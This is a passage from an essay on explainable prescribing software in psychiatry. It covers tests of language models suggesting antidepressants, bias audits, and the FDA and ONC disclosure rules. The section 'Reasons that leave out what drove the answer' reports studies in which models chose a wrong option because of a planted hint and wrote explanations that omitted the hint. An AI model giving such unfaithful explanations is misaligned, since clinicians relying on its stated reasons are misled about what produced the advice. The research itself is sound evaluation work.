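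Ghassemi and colleagues would put more effort into testing. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* quotes their argument that rigorous validation is "a more direct means" to the same goals. This argument is persuasive where good tests exist, but few tests in psychiatry measure how well a model chooses drugs.

One reply is to use readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as the main advocate of this for high-stakes medical decisions. The loss of accuracy that critics usually expect from readable models seems small for antidepressants, since adding a neural network to PETRUSHKA's regression barely improved its forecasts. A readable model can still be wrong, though, and a formula with dozens of coefficients is readable only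 to someone with time to study it.

Another reply is that explanations are useful to people who audit models, rather than to clinicians. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to check models for flaws and biases. The bone density example supports this. A clinician looking at a single X-ray may pass over a highlighted patch of bone, but a developer who sees the same patch highlighted in hundreds of elderly patients will realise that the model has learned the wrong thing. A developer of antidepressant software could also check whether a model relies on which trial a patient was in, or on which questions a clinic tends to leave blank.

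*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) takes the more moderate view that an explanation only has to be sufficient for the clinical need and the risk. This seems right for prescribing. A psychiatrist choosing between two similar SSRIs needs to know whether the program has ignored a previous drug failure, not how every layer of the network works. A plain list of inputs would show her this without any explanation method.

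### What clinicians ask to see

In interviews, clinicians usually welcome explanations. The doctors and nurses in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted them most for complex decisions and in a form that matched their own reasoning. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked the colours and quick overview of attribution charts, but also asked for the normal range of each measurement. One had to ask what a SHAP value was (SHAP is the standard software for Shapley values).

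Psychiatrists have similar hopes, with some reservations about their own role. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors, one psychiatrist hoped AI might detect subtypes of depression that he or she could not. One physician in Kleinerman and colleagues' study objected to fixed weights, saying that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". A primary care physician preferred fixed weights and wondered what the AI was for if doctors had to set the weights themselves.

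These preferences are a poor guide to what works. Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how closely they followed the accompanying advice. In the study by Kleinerman and colleagues, 59% of physicians said they had changed their choice of drug with the adjustable version, but the recorded choices show a change in only a third of cases. The gap would remain even if everyone whose first choice was missing had changed it. So if 90% of psychiatrists in a vendor's survey found the explanations helpful, that would be little evidence that they prescribed better.

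Clinicians understandably want explanations that match their own reasoning, but this preference is risky. A cardiovascular clinician approved of a chart because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Such a match reassures clinicians whether or not the recommendation is correct. The preference also conflicts with the psychiatrist's hope that AI would detect what psychiatrists miss, because the explanations from a model that had found a new subtype of depression would look strange to them.

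Kim and colleagues found little sign that physicians value facts about how a model was built and tested. In their experiment, 420 primary care physicians considered whether to prescribe an SSRI or to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment, with advice from an imaginary program. Some read five sentences about the program, and others read ten, which also covered where its developers had built it, what data they had used and its AUC. The extra facts had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decision or on how effective they thought the program was.

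The facts can still be useful even if they don't raise physicians' confidence, which shouldn't be the goal. A physician who learns that a program has an AUC of 0.60 should become less confident in it. A better experiment would describe a well-tested program to some physicians and a badly tested one to others, then compare how often each group follows the recommendations. Only about 4% of the physicians whom Kim and colleagues invited took part, so their result may not apply to the rest.

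The request for normal ranges is modest, but it may be one of the more useful ones because it draws attention to the facts the program used. In the experiments on wrong advice, the program generally had the right facts about the patient but made the wrong recommendation. A missing painkiller or an out-of-date symptom score is a different kind of error, which a physician can correct without understanding the model. In Maslej and colleagues' study, psychiatrists rated summaries that left out important details at 2.95, compared with 3.60 for good summaries, and rated wrong recommendations at 1.80, compared with 3.37 for correct ones. Missing information lowered their ratings much less than bad advice did, so a program that lists its inputs should probably also prompt the physician to confirm them.

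## Tests of language models that suggest psychiatric drugs

A physician can type a case into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and within seconds get a drug, a dose and several paragraphs of reasons, which is far more explanation than PETRUSHKA or the Aifred system provides. But a language model generates the reasons the same way it generates the drug name. Researchers have tested these models almost entirely on written cases rather than on patients.

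### How a language model arrives at a drug

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. After a description of a depressed patient and the words "I would start with", it might give "sertraline" 60% and "escitalopram" 25%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most products pick with some randomness, so the same question can produce sertraline one time and escitalopram the next.

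The 60% is the probability of a word, which depends on the texts the model learned from and on later training that rewarded some kinds of answer over others. A drug can score highly just because people write about it a lot. Aifred's percentages may have faults, but they are based on whether patients who took a drug went into remission.

A language model asked for the chance of remission on sertraline will give a number, but it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. Researchers can compare such numbers with real outcomes. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, for example, describes giving language models patients' clinical data and asking them to predict remission. Without a test like that for the model she is using, a physician should not take "about a 45% chance" as a literal probability.

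Some products search guidelines or papers first and add the passages they find to the prompt. This gives the physician sources to check and can supply evidence newer than the model's training data. The model still writes the answer, though, and it can misstate the passages or fail to use them.

A developer can also connect a language model to a separate model that predicts treatment outcomes. In the George Mason aid, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviews the patient, and a statistical algorithm based on patient records estimates the response to each antidepressant. All these designs can look the same on a screen, so a physician may have to ask the vendor which one she has.

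A plain language model draws on a huge body of text that nobody can list for the physician, and it has no stated formula for weighing symptom relief against side effects. But unlike the user of an outcome model, she can see exactly which facts about the patient she typed in.

### Written cases marked against experts

*Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression* (Perlis, 2023) tested GPT-4 on ten short cases in which a first antidepressant had failed. Jacobs and colleagues had used the same cases in their experiment on clinicians. For each case, GPT-4 rated every drug on a list five times, on a scale from best choice to contraindicated. Later studies used more cases and added guideline text to the prompt.

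| Test | Model | Matched the experts' best drug | Included a poor drug | Community clinicians' match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression after a failed drug, 2023 | GPT-4 | 76% of 50 runs | 48% | 36% |
| Bipolar depression, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 23% of 1,000 runs | 11% | 23% |
| Bipolar depression, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with guideline text | 51% of 1,000 runs | 12% | 23% |
| Treatment-resistant depression, 2025 | Qwen 2.5 7B with guideline summary | 36% of 320 runs | 0% | 13% |

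The 76% in the first row overstates GPT-4's performance because the model could put several drugs in its top category, while each clinician chose one. The other rows count only the model's first choice.

For *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) asked three experts to name the five best and five worst next treatments for each of 50 cases. Adding an excerpt from an American veterans' guideline to the prompt more than doubled the model's matches with the experts' choices. It didn't reduce the share of answers with at least one poor drug among the five suggested, although the researchers write as if it had. The number of answers with two poor drugs did fall, from 32 to none. The community clinicians included at least one poor drug in more than a fifth of their answers, a larger share than the model did.

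The 1,000 runs consist of 50 cases, each repeated 20 times with the model's randomness set to zero. The published margin of error on the 51% is about 3 percentage points, but it was calculated as if every run were a new case. If the model nearly always gave the same answer to the same case, the margin would be closer to 14 points.

Disagreement among experts is a bigger problem for these tests than sample size. In the bipolar study, pairs of experts agreed with a kappa of only 0.10 to 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Perlis and Verhaak (2025), two experts set the right answers for 20 cases of treatment-resistant depression. A second group of expert psychopharmacologists matched those answers 6.4% of the time, about half as often as community clinicians did. If other experts fail the test, it mainly measures how closely answers match those of two particular experts. The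 36% scored by Qwen, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Perfect agreement with experts would show only that the model prescribes as they do, not that patients benefit. None of these studies checked whether patients get better more often on the experts' first choice than on their third. Patients may do no better on the first choice, since the average differences between antidepressants are small. The figures for poor choices are more useful to a physician, because many contraindications rest on known harms, such as seizures with bupropion. In the bipolar study, however, a drug counted as poor if even one of the three experts listed it.

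A written case also presents the relevant facts in one organized paragraph, which patients rarely do. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 systematic review, found 14 studies of language models as decision support. Thirteen used written cases, and the other was a simulated training exercise.

### Newer models and the wording of the question

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They wrote 19 psychiatric cases, each in three versions: a clinician's note, a relative's description and a patient's hurried message. They asked five questions about each version, such as what the model would recommend or whether it would recommend any medication. They put each question to every model three times, which produced 35,055 answers. They did not define right answers,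 because experts disagree.

They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments from −3 to +3 as first choices for the same cases. The ratings for drugs look mostly conventional. For example, sertraline averaged 3.0 and fluvoxamine 2.9 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But depending on the model, 3% to 14% of its recommendations, including those for therapies and procedures, were treatments it had rated below zero for the same case.

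The antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone scored slightly below zero as first choices for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned them suggested adding them after a partial response to another drug. A test that only counted drug names would have marked many of these sensible answers as errors.

The wording of the question greatly affected how often the model recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model named the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When asked about medication, it named the drug in 91%, 83% and 79%. However, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the other two usually described symptoms, so the differences between groups may come from the diagnosis as much as from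 who was asking. Either way, a physician gets a fuller answer by naming the diagnosis and asking specifically about drugs. Her patient may already have received a different list from the same chatbot.

### Changing only the patient's identity

In an identity-swap test, researchers give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's race, sex or another characteristic. If the advice consistently differs, that characteristic must be the cause. Researchers can't do this with real patients, who differ in many ways at once. These tests are meant to detect unintended influence, whereas developers of race-specific outcome models include race on purpose.

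In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) gave ten cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. One version of each case left out race, another implied that the patient was African American, and a third stated it. Diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed inferior treatment when the case implied or stated the patient's race. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* reports that the bias was worst in the schizophrenia cases.

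The study's two raters scored 120 answers, which is only one answer from each of the four models to each of the three versions of the ten cases. If a model suggests drug A in 70% of runs and drug B in 30%, whatever the patient's race, two runs will disagree 42% of the time, and anyone comparing a single pair could mistake this for bias. The findings are a good reason to test further, but they don't establish how biased each model is.

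*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares the effect of changing a patient's race or sex with the variation from running the same prompt again. It also tests indirect cues, since a model might give the same advice whether a case says "Black" or "white" but change its advice in response to subtler signs of race.

Perlis and colleagues ran each version of their bipolar cases through the model five times. With the guideline text, the model matched the experts in 48.4% of runs for Black women and 53.2% for white men, a statistically significant difference. But it suggested a poor drug slightly more often for white men (13.2% versus 10.4%). The researchers think the difference may be due to chance. In their 2025 study of treatment-resistant depression, Perlis and Verhaak found no meaningful difference by race or gender.

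The largest test is from emergency medicine. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine models 1,000 cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Flathers and colleagues summarise the results as showing that background affected how often the models suggested urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health services. With that many answers, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* lists some smaller medical studies that found racial differences and others that found none.

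Other facts about a patient can also lead a model to suggest the wrong treatment. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, Llama chose the treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in 35% of its answers about a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It did so only when the patient had a history of sexual trauma. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the right treatment every time, so a bias found in one model may be absent from another.

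### An antidepressant aid and 500 simulated patients

A system can also make mistakes while collecting information from a patient, before it recommends a drug, as the George Mason aid did in its 500 simulated conversations. Shawon and colleagues built 60 medical profiles for these conversations from patterns in real records. GPT-4.1 played the patients, who could be cooperative, distracted or hostile.

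When a patient mentions an illness or a medicine, the aid searches its vocabulary for similar medical terms, and GPT-4.1 picks the best match. Only that match reaches the algorithm that estimates drug response. Matching accuracy ranged from 47.6% for patients with limited health literacy to 81.9% for those with proficient health literacy. For patients who spoke in the brief, flat style typical of depression, it was 62.0%, which is poor for an aid meant for depressed people.

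The researchers scored the aid's recommendations with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a program makes wrong recommendations or misses right ones. The score was 0.73 for patients with proficient literacy and 0.48 for those with limited literacy. Because the patients were simulated, the scores do not measure whether anyone would recover.

Some of the loss looks easy to prevent. Across all patients, the first match was right 65.9% of the time, but the right term was among the top 20 candidates 80.2% of the time. If the aid displayed "Do you mean fluoxetine?" when a match was uncertain, it could probably recover many of the correct terms that were not ranked first.

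The aid missed about one in six medicines, compared with about one in 18 diagnoses. Medicines are the worst information to lose when choosing an antidepressant, because current and past medicines determine interactions and show what has already failed. The aid also recorded 84 medicines that weren't in the profiles, though some probably came from the simulated patients, who occasionally mentioned a painkiller of their own accord.

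Real interviews could go better than the simulated ones, because a patient may bring her pill bottles and a physician can correct the list. They could also go worse, because the simulated patients had about eight medical facts each, while a typical record in the database has about 99. GPT-4.1 also played both sides of the conversation, so both sides may have had the same weaknesses. Shawon and colleagues plan a trial with real patients.

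A physician who reviews the aid's summary may not catch its errors. When the researchers replaced some facts with similar ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension", their two human checkers often disagreed about whether the patient had described the condition accurately (kappa 0.30).

### Reasons that leave out what drove the answer

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of those runs, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, so a reader would see an argument for the wrong answer with no sign that a hint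 had led to it.

A physician who writes "I'm thinking of duloxetine, do you agree?" is also giving a hint. Her hint is milder than a line that states the correct answer, so it may have less effect, but she would be wise to ask without naming a drug.

Many recent models write out their working before the answer, but products often hide this working. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in 93.0% of its working and in 0.0% of its answers. In such a case, a physician who reads only the answer never sees information that the model wrote down.

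Researchers have also removed a fact that a model gave as a reason and asked the question again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models this way on 150 exam questions, and the answer changed only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues removed the steps of the models' stated reasoning one at a time, and about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

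These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. If a patient has both epilepsy and bulimia, each is a good reason to avoid bupropion, so removing one shouldn't change the advice. This may also explain why, in Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a reason changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). In a clear case, several facts support the same answer, but when a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, any small change may switch its answer. The hint experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

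A reader can sometimes see from the text alone that a model's reasons don't support its recommendation. In Perlis's 2023 study, GPT-4 often rated drugs as good options for obese patients even when its output included a warning that they could cause weight gain. It also listed interactions that don't exist, such as one between SSRIs and the antibiotic amoxicillin. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a physician should still look up any interaction that affects her choice.

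### Checks a physician can make

If the answer cites a source, the physician should open it to check whether it exists, supports the claim and covers patients like hers. Often the answer cites no source she can open. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, 30% of answers about medication mentioned the FDA, usually to say that a drug was approved, but only 7% of answers to clinicians mentioned NICE, the British guideline body. FDA approval doesn't show that a drug is the best choice for a particular patient.

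A physician can check how stable an answer is by asking again in different words in a new conversation. When Bolla and colleagues reworded their questions without changing the facts, the most consistent model kept its answer 90% of the time and the least consistent 49%. Asking repeatedly can also reveal a rare error. In three of Perlis's ten cases, GPT-4 endorsed a poor choice of drug in one run out of five. At that rate, the chance of not seeing the error is 80% for a physician who asks once and 51% for one who asks three times.

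A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In two of the same ten cases, GPT-4 endorsed a poor drug all five times, and in two it missed the best drug every time. Agreement between two models is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between independent colleagues, because the models learned from much the same text. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their stated reasons. The 8.8% probably understates how similar their reasons were, since a single model's reasons overlapped about as little from one run to the next, perhaps because the wording changed.

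The physician can also change a fact that should matter. If the model suggests bupropion, she can add a history of seizures, and the model should stop suggesting it. For the 52-year-old man with back pain, adding ibuprofen should at least produce a warning about bleeding with duloxetine, and adding heavy drinking should produce one about his liver. If the answer stays the same, she has good reason to think the model is neglecting that fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that this test differs from checking whether the stated reasons support the current answer, and that a model can pass either test and fail the other.

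The physician can then change a detail that shouldn't affect the recommendation, such as the patient's job or home town. She can change the patient's race if the choice is between sertraline and escitalopram, but for some drugs the patient's identity is medically relevant. Sex matters for valproate because of its risks in pregnancy, and ancestry matters for carbamazepine because the gene variants linked to its severe skin reaction are more common in some populations. She should run the original prompt several times first, or she may mistake ordinary variation in the answers for bias.

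Few physicians could do all this during an appointment. It is more practical to test a model on a dozen invented cases before relying on it, and to repeat the test from time to time because developers can update the model without notice. Flathers and colleagues could specify a dated version for only five of their 41 models. They cite a November 2026 paper in which Perlis showed that a model's advice on depression can change without notice even when its weights and the prompt stay the same. For a straightforward choice of first antidepressant, reading the guideline may be quicker.

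## What developers are expected to disclose

A physician can test a chatbot on invented cases, but she can't learn from those tests which trials a ranking is based on or which patients those trials excluded. She depends on the developer for that information. In the United States, the main legal reason for a developer to disclose it is that doing so can keep the software from counting as a medical device.

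### Four criteria in American device law

Software intended to help diagnose or treat a disease is normally a medical device under American law, which puts it under FDA oversight. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some clinical decision support. The agency explains how it reads the exception in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, shortened here:

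1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

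The criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do, and the developer normally judges first whether its software meets them. If it concludes that the software does, the FDA does not have to agree before the software goes on sale.

A ranking of antidepressants based on age, symptoms and current medicines should easily meet criteria 1 and 2, because these inputs are ordinary medical information. It should also meet criterion 3, since the FDA accepts prioritised lists of treatments for glaucoma and arthritis. But criterion 3 covers only recommendations to professionals, and software that advises patients is a device. PETRUSHKA shows its three recommended drugs to the patient and physician together. The guidance has no example of a shared screen, so it is unclear how the FDA would treat one.

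That leaves criterion 4, which is the one that gives developers a reason to disclose anything.

### What the FDA recommends for independent review

The guidance isn't binding. A developer may take a different approach if the professional can still review the basis of the recommendations. To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide the following:

- **Purpose.** The intended use, the intended user and the patient population.
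- **Inputs.** The information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- **Method, data and validation.** A plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies that tested it. The physician should be able to judge whether the patients in the data resemble hers, and whether performance is untested or uneven in some groups.
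- **This patient.** The relevant facts about the patient, along with what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected values.

If nobody has entered a medication list for the 52-year-old man with back pain, a program that follows the last recommendation shows that the list is missing instead of counting the blank as "no medications". The physician can then ask him about ibuprofen.

The FDA expects these disclosures however complex the software is, even if the method is proprietary. It also warns against information overload and wants developers to put the details that matter most for the decision first. Simply linking to a 90-page technical file doesn't really follow this advice.

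The FDA's main worry is automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticizes the agency for supporting this concern with a single aviation paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the experiments on radiologists and prescribers support the concern. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Criterion 4 assumes that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so and will notice what is wrong with it, but explanations haven't reliably protected clinicians from bad advice.

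### What changed from 2022

The FDA read the law more strictly in its 2022 guidance. According to King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, software failed criterion 3 if it gave a patient's probability of having a disease, made a time-critical recommendation, or offered one option instead of several. The January 2026 version relaxes some of these restrictions.

The FDA still holds that a specific directive fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency won't enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The new policy is unlikely to help a program that shows a single drug as a first antidepressant, because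 the Canadian guideline lists 17 first-line choices and the developer would have to argue that the other 16 were inappropriate for the patient.

Risk scores have also become more acceptable under the guidance, which now includes programs that estimate the risk of a cardiovascular event or of death within a year of a lung transplant. This should make it easier to show a percentage chance of remission, as Aifred does.

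Cooley seems to have misread the FDA's guidance on a point that matters a great deal for antidepressant software. It lists predicting a patient's response to an intervention among the functions that make software a device. The FDA's text has no such example, and in one of its examples, software that identifies which class of allergy drug is likely to relieve a patient's symptoms best can be exempt. Choosing an antidepressant is more serious than choosing a hay fever tablet, but under the guidance, predicting a patient's response doesn't by itself rule out an exemption.

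The FDA also now addresses time-critical decisions mainly under criterion 4, on the grounds that a professional who must act quickly doesn't have time to review the basis of a recommendation. This hardly affects the choice of an antidepressant, which doesn't have to be made within minutes. It could affect a program that recommends an injection for a violently agitated patient in an emergency department.

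In its guidance, the FDA lists AI among the methods a developer should describe, and one of its examples is an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. Covington's claim that the guidance is silent on AI is therefore slightly too strong. But no example covers a chatbot that advises physicians, or AI-written prescription renewals, which at least one state has allowed under a waiver.

### The depression example

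The guidance ends with the example of a program that ranks treatments for depression. The program analyses reported outcomes in a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis, demographics and other facts from the record. The FDA classes it as a device even though its purpose and users are clear, the decision isn't urgent, and the physician can see which facts it uses.

The guidance also describes a nearly identical program for cancer drugs that the FDA says meets criterion 4, so comparing the two shows what the depression program lacks.

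| | Cancer program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ranked list of approved drugs | Ranked list of authorised treatments |
| Source of the ranking | Outcomes in a database of clinical studies | Outcomes in a database of clinical studies |
| Patient facts used | Identified | Identified |
| Full study reports | Identified, with a summary of each study's strength | Not available to the user |
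| Studies closest to this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings and contraindications | Shown | Not shown |
| Status | Not a device, if it meets the other criteria | Device |

So the FDA isn't treating psychiatry as a special case. The developer could presumably make the depression program exempt without changing its calculation, by making the study reports available, marking the closest studies and adding the warnings from the drug labels.

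Of these, marking the closest studies is probably the most useful to a physician. Suppose the program ranks duloxetine first for the man with back pain, based on 12 trials. She won't read 12 trial reports during an appointment. If the screen marks one trial as the closest match, she can open that one and may find in a minute that it excluded heavy drinkers. She then knows that the evidence doesn't cover him if he drinks heavily, which she couldn't have learned from a drug name and a score.

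Criterion 4 concerns what the physician can review and sets no minimum standard for accuracy. A developer could attach every report to a poor drug ranking, describe its disappointing validation results honestly, and still qualify. The physician would then be the only person checking whether the ranking was any good.

### Whether a model fitted to pooled trials could qualify

The program in the example searches a database of studies. Aifred's model instead calculates its percentages for a patient from weights that its developers have already fitted to patients in 22 studies.

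Nothing technical prevents a developer in this position from listing the studies and linking to the published reports. But the model was trained on individual patients' records, which the developer usually can't share, and the reports only summarise those records. A physician could therefore read all 22 reports and still be unable to reproduce any of the model's percentages.

Finding the closest studies is harder, because the network contains no list of them. The developer would have to build a separate search of the training data. For the man with back pain, the search might find 310 men of similar age and severity, of whom 140 took duloxetine in three trials and two took escitalopram with bupropion (the numbers are invented). The physician could then see that the forecast for duloxetine rests on a fair number of similar men and the forecast for the combination on almost none. The search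 wouldn't explain the ranking, because the network never compared the patient with these men.

PETRUSHKA's design suits the FDA's standard better because its estimates of the differences between drugs come mainly from trials. If it ranks sertraline above duloxetine, the developers could show which trials connect the two drugs, how large the estimated difference is, and how uncertain that estimate is.

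The FDA's mammography example is a better guide to what it expects of a learned model. In the example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails criterion 4 because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs and gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, how cases were distributed by site and ethnicity, or which key variables were behind a recommendation. The FDA doesn't ask for study reports here, so a learned model seems able to qualify if its developer supplies this information.

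Aifred's developers have published much of this kind of information.

| What the FDA's examples call for | What Aifred publishes or shows |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Treatment, age, sex, race or ethnicity, and 22 answers about symptoms |
| Make-up of the data | 22 studies and 9,042 patients, with the number on each treatment |
| Independence of the test data | 875 patients held back, but from the same studies |
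| Key variables for this patient | The five most influential answers for each treatment |
| Studies closest to this patient | Not among the items shown with the forecast |
| Warnings and contraindications | Outside the model, which predicts only remission |

The five most influential answers might satisfy the FDA's wording on key variables, but they may still not show why escitalopram ranks above venlafaxine.

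A language model on its own would have much more trouble meeting criterion 4. Its developer can't describe its data well enough for a physician to judge whether it represents her patients, and the model's written reasons may leave out what produced the answer. A general chatbot may fall outside device regulation without meeting criterion 4 if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

### Cognitive impairment and genetic data

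Another of the FDA's examples, which at first seems more lenient, is a program that creates a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. The plan can include medicines and is based on the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. A professional then reviews and finalises it. The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against this program, even though the program offers a single plan, while the depression program offers a list.

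The FDA uses the cognitive impairment program to explain its policy on single recommendations, and assumes that the program meets the other criteria, including criterion 4. If the developer withheld the basis of the plan, the program would presumably fail criterion 4, as the depression program does. If the program also analysed PET scans, it would be a device however well the developer explained it, because software that analyses medical images fails criterion 1. The same would apply to the experimental algorithms that chose between sertraline and bupropion partly from functional MRI.

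The FDA treats a genetic sequence, or a file of a patient's variants from a sequencing machine, as a pattern, so software that reads one and recommends treatments is a device. But software that lists the drugs matching a lung cancer mutation can be exempt when a physician types in the result of an FDA-authorised test for that mutation.

For the man whose record includes a CYP2C19 result, whether a program is a device could therefore depend on the form of the data. A program that reads his raw sequence file is a device, but one that takes the words "poor metaboliser" from a laboratory report may not be, as long as the result counts as ordinary medical information. The FDA generally counts a test result as such if its use is consistent with the test's FDA-required labelling, but it is less clear whether a test the agency has never authorised can meet that condition.

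In the agency's cardiovascular example, an otherwise acceptable program counts as a device if it also uses data on genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. The same would seem to apply to a program that used SLC6A4 to choose an antidepressant, against CPIC's advice.

### What follows if software is a device

Software that fails a criterion can still be legal, but its developer may have to show the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. The requirements depend on the type of device and its risk, and the FDA chooses not to enforce them for some low-risk functions. Physicians can use software regulated as a device, just as they use blood pressure monitors.

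A prescriber might prefer a program that has gone through FDA review, because someone outside the company has examined the evidence. The phrase "not a medical device" in a brochure usually means only that the developer believes its software meets the four criteria for exemption. A transparent program could be exempt without ever having been tested on patients, and a black-box model could still be a device even if it has performed very well in a randomised trial.

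### The health-records rule and its repeal

Until recently, a second American rule required developers to make disclosures in a standard form. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so developers had a strong incentive to comply.

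From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes." Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on AI in health care, describes what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell developers, "show me the source attributes!"

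ONC proposed dropping the disclosure requirements in December 2025. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists what the rule removes, including the attributes, users' access to them and the risk-management duties. ONC abolished 14 of its 60 certification criteria rather than the 34 it had planned, but it still dropped the disclosure requirements.

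Nonalgorithmic summarises the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The claim about clinicians is plausible, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues such information had little effect on physicians' confidence.

Some commenters on the proposal argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, rather than clinicians in the middle of an appointment. This seems the stronger argument, because a pharmacist on a purchasing committee who reads that a model has no data on patients over 70 can protect older patients throughout the hospital, even if no physician reads the disclosure. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association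 asked ONC to keep the requirement.

Leaving the matter to the FDA also creates a gap, because much decision support is exempt from FDA review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the non-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for such tools. This is a slight overstatement, because a developer that hides the basis of its recommendations should lose the exemption under criterion 4. But the FDA only recommends what developers should disclose, and nobody checks in advance.

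Psychiatrists choosing antidepressant software may lose little in practice. HTI-1 applied to the makers of certified record systems and the tools they supplied, so it did not cover a separate web tool that a clinic opened in a browser. Developers may also keep the information available voluntarily. A hospital that wants to be sure of getting the information now has to require it in the contract, and should also require an update whenever the model changes. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of the year.

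### The non-discrimination rule

The non-discrimination rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, it has required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools.

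The rule doesn't ban such inputs. A clinic could use the Aifred model, which includes age, sex and race or ethnicity, or a model built for African American patients. The clinic would need some reason to think the tool didn't lead to worse care for a protected group, and an obvious question is how many patients from that group were in the test data.

The duty falls on the clinic, which depends on the developer for the information. ONC's source attributes were meant to help with this, and the repeal removes that help but not the clinic's duty. A clinic can still ask, and a developer that wants the sale will probably answer, but a small practice using a free tool has much less leverage.

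### European rules

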